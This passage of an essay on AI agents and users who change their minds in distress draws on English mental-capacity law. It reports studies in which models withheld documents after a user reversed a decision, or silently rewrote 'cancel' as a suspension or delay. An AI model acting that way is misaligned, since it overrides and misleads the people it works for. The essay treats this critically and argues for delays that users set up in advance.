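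Fovargue objects to contingent declarations because the *Mental Capacity Act* tests capacity at the time of the decision, whereas a judge who rules in advance doesn't know when the patient will lose capacity, why, or what she will need by then. Hayden said his ruling kept R's options open, since many women change their minds in labour. Fovargue replies that it allows only a change of mind in favour of treatment, because a woman who has agreed to treatment cannot refuse it once she has lost capacity. Fovargue also asks why a hospital could not seek a contingent declaration about any patient if these declarations are acceptable.

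R's case makes these objections hard to dismiss because the court authorised something she had opposed while capable. CD's declaration is easier to defend because it mostly carried out her own plan. An AI agent should have only plans like CD's, which the user has written or clearly agreed to. A clause in a company's terms of service that lets an agent delay "distressed" instructions would be closer to what happened to R.

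The agent must also be able to recognise the trigger. Carers who live with someone may learn to spot a crisis, but an agent reading text cannot reliably spot panic. A usable plan would therefore depend on facts such as the type of instruction and the time, for example "if I cancel the operation, wait until morning".

### Binding a later self

An advance instruction is a direction someone gives while calm about what should happen if they later say something different in distress. JH's written advance decision to refuse certain hospital tests was a formal version. Hayden said in R's case that a valid advance decision would bind the court, even if a woman used it to refuse a caesarean. By making one, she has "consciously waived the right to change her mind" if she loses capacity.

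R's remark about caesareans did not meet that standard. A woman might refuse a caesarean needed to save her own life but accept one needed to save her baby, and R did not address this difference. An advance decision has to identify the circumstances it applies to, and a witness has to see the person sign it. These formalities make people think about the situation they may face.

The heart patient needs a different kind of instruction, because he wants help to go through with something, and English law is less clear about that kind. Commenting on SR's case, Mental Capacity Law and Policy raises the question of whether she could have bound herself in advance to accept a caesarean, and even restraint, despite what she might say on the day. It treats this as an ethical question as well as a legal one.

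One difficulty is that people do change their minds. Hayden asked what staff should do if a woman who had lost capacity were screaming for help that a court had forbidden. Butler-Cole asks how anyone could tell whether an objection comes from lost capacity or "just a change of view". An agent can't tell either, so its user should not be able to give up the right to change his mind. But he could reasonably agree to wait a few hours before the agent acts on the change.

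He also needs a way to withdraw the advance instruction, or he is stuck with a decision he made weeks ago. But if he can cancel it instantly, he will probably do so in the middle of a panic. A workable compromise is to make a withdrawal take effect after the same delay as the hold.

### Rules that only say "ask"

People may not write useful rules even when they have the chance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The 35 people in the third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each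 of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed each action individually. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. Some had said before the task that the agent should never do a particular thing, but approved it in 24 of the 56 cases where the agent asked.

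Nobody in the study was frightened or had real money at stake, and Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the rule-writing group rather than at random. The broad categories may also have made people reluctant to commit to a firm rule, since a "never" rule for spending would have blocked a taxi they needed. But a "never" rule for private data would have blocked only unrequested actions, and most people still chose "ask" for that category.

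An "ask me whether I'm sure" rule would do little for the heart patient, because he would still be deciding while panicking and would probably say yes. A "wait until nine" rule sets the delay in advance. Yan suggests a similar safeguard for reversible actions, a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### An agent that learns someone's values

An agent might help its user write a better instruction by learning what matters to them. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested something like this for advance care planning, in which people say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Fifteen people aged 40 or over told an agent built on GPT-4o about their values and how they would trade a longer life against pain and cost. In each of five imagined situations, such as incurable cancer, they decided whether they would want resuscitation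 and then saw the agent's recommendation.

The volunteers agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 87%. But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then changed their mind. The agent matched people's first choices only 56 times, or 75%. That is still respectable, given that Sim and colleagues cite evidence that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The comparison is loose, though, because the volunteers were reasonably healthy people imagining illness, and the agent learned from their answers as they gave them.

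Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one of their stated preferences during a single session. The agent might have helped them think, or it might have talked them out of their own views. An agent that helps write the instructions it will later enforce could shape them to suit itself, so the user should write down his wishes before the agent suggests anything. Because preferences can change this quickly, an instruction about one operation should expire when that operation is over.

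Some participants wanted the agent to act as a proxy while a human kept the final say. For a panicking user, a modest version of this role seems best. The agent could quote back what he wrote earlier and let him decide.

### Agents that cling to the old plan

Shared history can also make an agent resist a user's change of mind when no one has authorized it to. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models discuss a business decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then reversed the decision without explanation and asked for a letter carrying out the new one.

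The models withheld the letter in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of its 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it every time. When Yang made the same requests with no earlier conversation, the five models available for that test wrote all 130 letters, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance. In a second scenario, a founder decided not to take a company public and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote the email as asked in 9 of 90 responses, withheld it in 45, and in 36 wrote one that changed the decision to a pause or delay.

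Yang then tested how people react. In a role-play, 360 participants asked an assistant to write a letter cancelling an investment they had championed. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies.

| Assistant's response | Sent cancellation | Sent "suspension" instead | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the user's own earlier reason | 47% | 0% | 53% |
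| Reopened the decision without citing history | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Asked permission to give its view | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Silently wrote a suspension letter | 12% | 75% | 13% |

The result for silent substitution is the most worrying. Three quarters of that group sent a letter that did not do what they had asked, and on average they felt no more pressured than people whose assistant had obeyed. Of the 45 who sent it, 34 said afterwards they wanted a suspension, but 11 still said they wanted to cancel. An agent that turns "cancel my operation" into "please postpone my operation" would do the same to a patient, who might never notice.

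Newer models may behave differently from these. But an agent that has spent weeks helping someone prepare for surgery has the kind of history that caused the problem, and many panicking users will not explain why they have changed their minds.

Yang also describes a user who welcomed an assistant's resistance. A programmer who wanted to learn had told the assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. This is only one anecdote, but the programmer had set that rule, whereas the models in the experiment had inferred theirs.

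### An independent decision and a voice for the person

The case of S, the veterinary nurse with pre-eclampsia, shows what can happen when a judge hears from only one side. Legal Action Group reports that the hospital told the judge she had been in labour for 24 hours, which was untrue. It did not mention that she had capacity or that she had a solicitor, and nobody told her or the solicitor about the hearing. The judge heard no evidence and gave her no way to have the order changed. The Court of Appeal later held that an order made this way gave the hospital no defence to a claim for trespass.

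The Court of Appeal then issued guidelines in *MS, R (on the application of) v Collins & Anor* (1998). Hospitals should identify doubts about capacity early, and in serious cases an independent psychiatrist should assess the patient. She should have a lawyer, or the Official Solicitor if she can't instruct one. The judge should hear both sides and learn about the risks, the alternatives and, if possible, her reasons for refusing. Someone should also tell her exactly what the judge has ordered. Hospitals may depart from the guidelines when the delay from following them would endanger the patient.

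An agent could ask a second AI model to check its judgment that a user is panicking. This would catch some careless errors, but two models with similar training may misread the same kinds of people. A human reviewer would be more independent, but only if they saw the user's actual messages. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is in the same position as the judge in S's case.

Human review also takes a lot of time. The detector in the earlier worked example raised 5,850 flags per 100,000 refusals, which would take 975 hours to review at ten minutes each. Companies could staff this for rare and serious steps such as alerts, but probably not for every overnight hold.

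OpenAI already uses human review for one kind of alert. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that OpenAI began offering to adults in May. A user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person. It also encourages the user to contact them first and suggests how to start the conversation.

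A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case and aims to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text or app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggests checking in, but includes no details or transcripts of the chat. The user can remove or replace the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

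This includes several of the protections in the court's guidelines. The user chooses the contact in advance and hears about a possible alert before anyone sends it, and a person checks the machine's assessment. However, the user has no advocate, and the reviewers work for OpenAI. A user warned of an alert may also stop talking or remove the contact. That is a drawback, but a contact the user could not remove would be dangerous if, say, a controlling partner had insisted on the role.

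OpenAI published no figures with the announcement on how many people use Trusted Contact, how many alerts its reviewers send or how many of those alerts are mistaken. The feature covers only self-harm. Extending it to panic would produce many more flags, based on weaker evidence, about people who are mostly in no danger.

### The mildest step first

The English rule about less restrictive options protects people from a drastic measure when a smaller one could fix the problem. CD's plan, for example, started from the expectation that she would co-operate.

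Even a question, which seems like the mildest step an agent can take, may change what a user does. Yang's participants were much less likely to send the letter when the assistant asked whether they wanted its opinion. Perhaps the question gave them time for second thoughts, since 43% of people in the obedient condition also ended up preferring a suspension. They were also playing a role with fictional money, so they may have given up more easily than someone cancelling an operation. Still, repeated questions could wear down a frightened person who has a good reason to cancel.

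A hold the user agreed to beforehand may therefore be less intrusive than an argument. The agent tells the heart patient when it will send his message and how to reach the hospital sooner, without trying to persuade him. An agent could also hold only the step that is hard to reverse. If the patient asks it to cancel the operation, the taxi and his daughter's hotel room, and the hotel allows free rebooking, the agent can cancel the room at once.

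### Time limits, records and review

A time limit is easy to build into software, which can send a message at nine o'clock without anyone remembering to do it. The developer only has to make sure the agent can't extend the deadline.

Records let someone else check what happened. For each hold, the agent should save the user's instruction, the rule it applied, the time and the outcome, and let the user read all of it. A log of someone's episodes of panic is sensitive, so the company should normally receive only totals.

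Those totals could show how many people stick to their decision after a delay, which psychiatrists can rarely measure. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 cancellations overnight and 900 users still want to cancel in the morning. Either the rule is mostly delaying considered decisions or the delay is too short to help, and in both cases the company should consider changing or dropping the rule. An outside body should see the totals too, because a company that profits from the holds might prefer to leave the rule unchanged. Brokers must already review every hold they place on a customer's account.

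These figures would have limits. Some users will ring the hospital themselves, and others may give up because the delay discouraged them. A user who withdraws a cancellation in the morning was not necessarily panicking the night before.

### A cancelled operation

Suppose the heart patient has agreed to a bypass and his agent has booked it for noon on a Friday. Three weeks before, while calm, he tells the agent that he may lose his nerve and writes a rule for it to follow. The agent should hold any cancellation until the next 9 a.m., but send it at once if the operation would start before then. Any change to the rule takes effect after twelve hours, and the rule expires after the operation. He chooses not to name a contact because he is ashamed of his fear and doesn't want his daughter to know.

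At 3:04 on Thursday morning, he writes that he can't do it and tells the agent to cancel immediately. The agent tells him that it will send the cancellation at nine, as he asked, gives him the hospital's night number and shows him what he wrote three weeks earlier. It does not try to work out whether he has capacity. A racing heart and trouble breathing can be signs of either panic or a heart attack, so the agent should also tell him to call an ambulance if he has chest pain or feels ill.

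He orders the agent to send the message now and then to delete the rule. The deletion wouldn't take effect until three in the afternoon, so it changes nothing. This frustrates him, but he can still ring the hospital, and the hold doesn't commit him to surgery because no surgeon may operate without his consent. If he tells the agent to leave the matter to him, that is an order to stop, and the agent must obey it.

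The agent does not contact his daughter, because he chose not to name her. Nobody needs to review the six-hour delay, because he set it up himself. At half past eight the agent calls him. If he says he wants the operation after all, it discards the cancellation. If he still wants to cancel, or doesn't answer, it sends the message at nine, using the word "cancel" rather than "postpone".

If the agent sends the cancellation when he doesn't answer, he could lose the operation because he slept late. But if silence kept the booking, an agent whose task was to get him to surgery would have a reason not to wake him. He could still choose that default when he writes the rule, as long as he understands that the agent might then end up refusing to cancel rather than just delaying.

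The real heart patient kept refusing after he had calmed down, so he would probably have cancelled at nine. MB had changed her mind by the next morning and might well have kept her booking.

Without the advance instruction, the agent would have much less justification for waiting. It could ask once whether he wanted to hold the message until the hospital's office opens. If the company had clearly told him about a short overnight delay during setup and let him turn it off, the agent could apply that delay. Otherwise, it should send the cancellation when he repeats the instruction.

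The hold doesn't help if he panics at eleven on Friday, already in a hospital gown, because it would last until the next nine o'clock, after the operation. The agent should send the cancellation immediately and suggest that he tell the nurse, who can ask the anaesthetist to come and talk to him.
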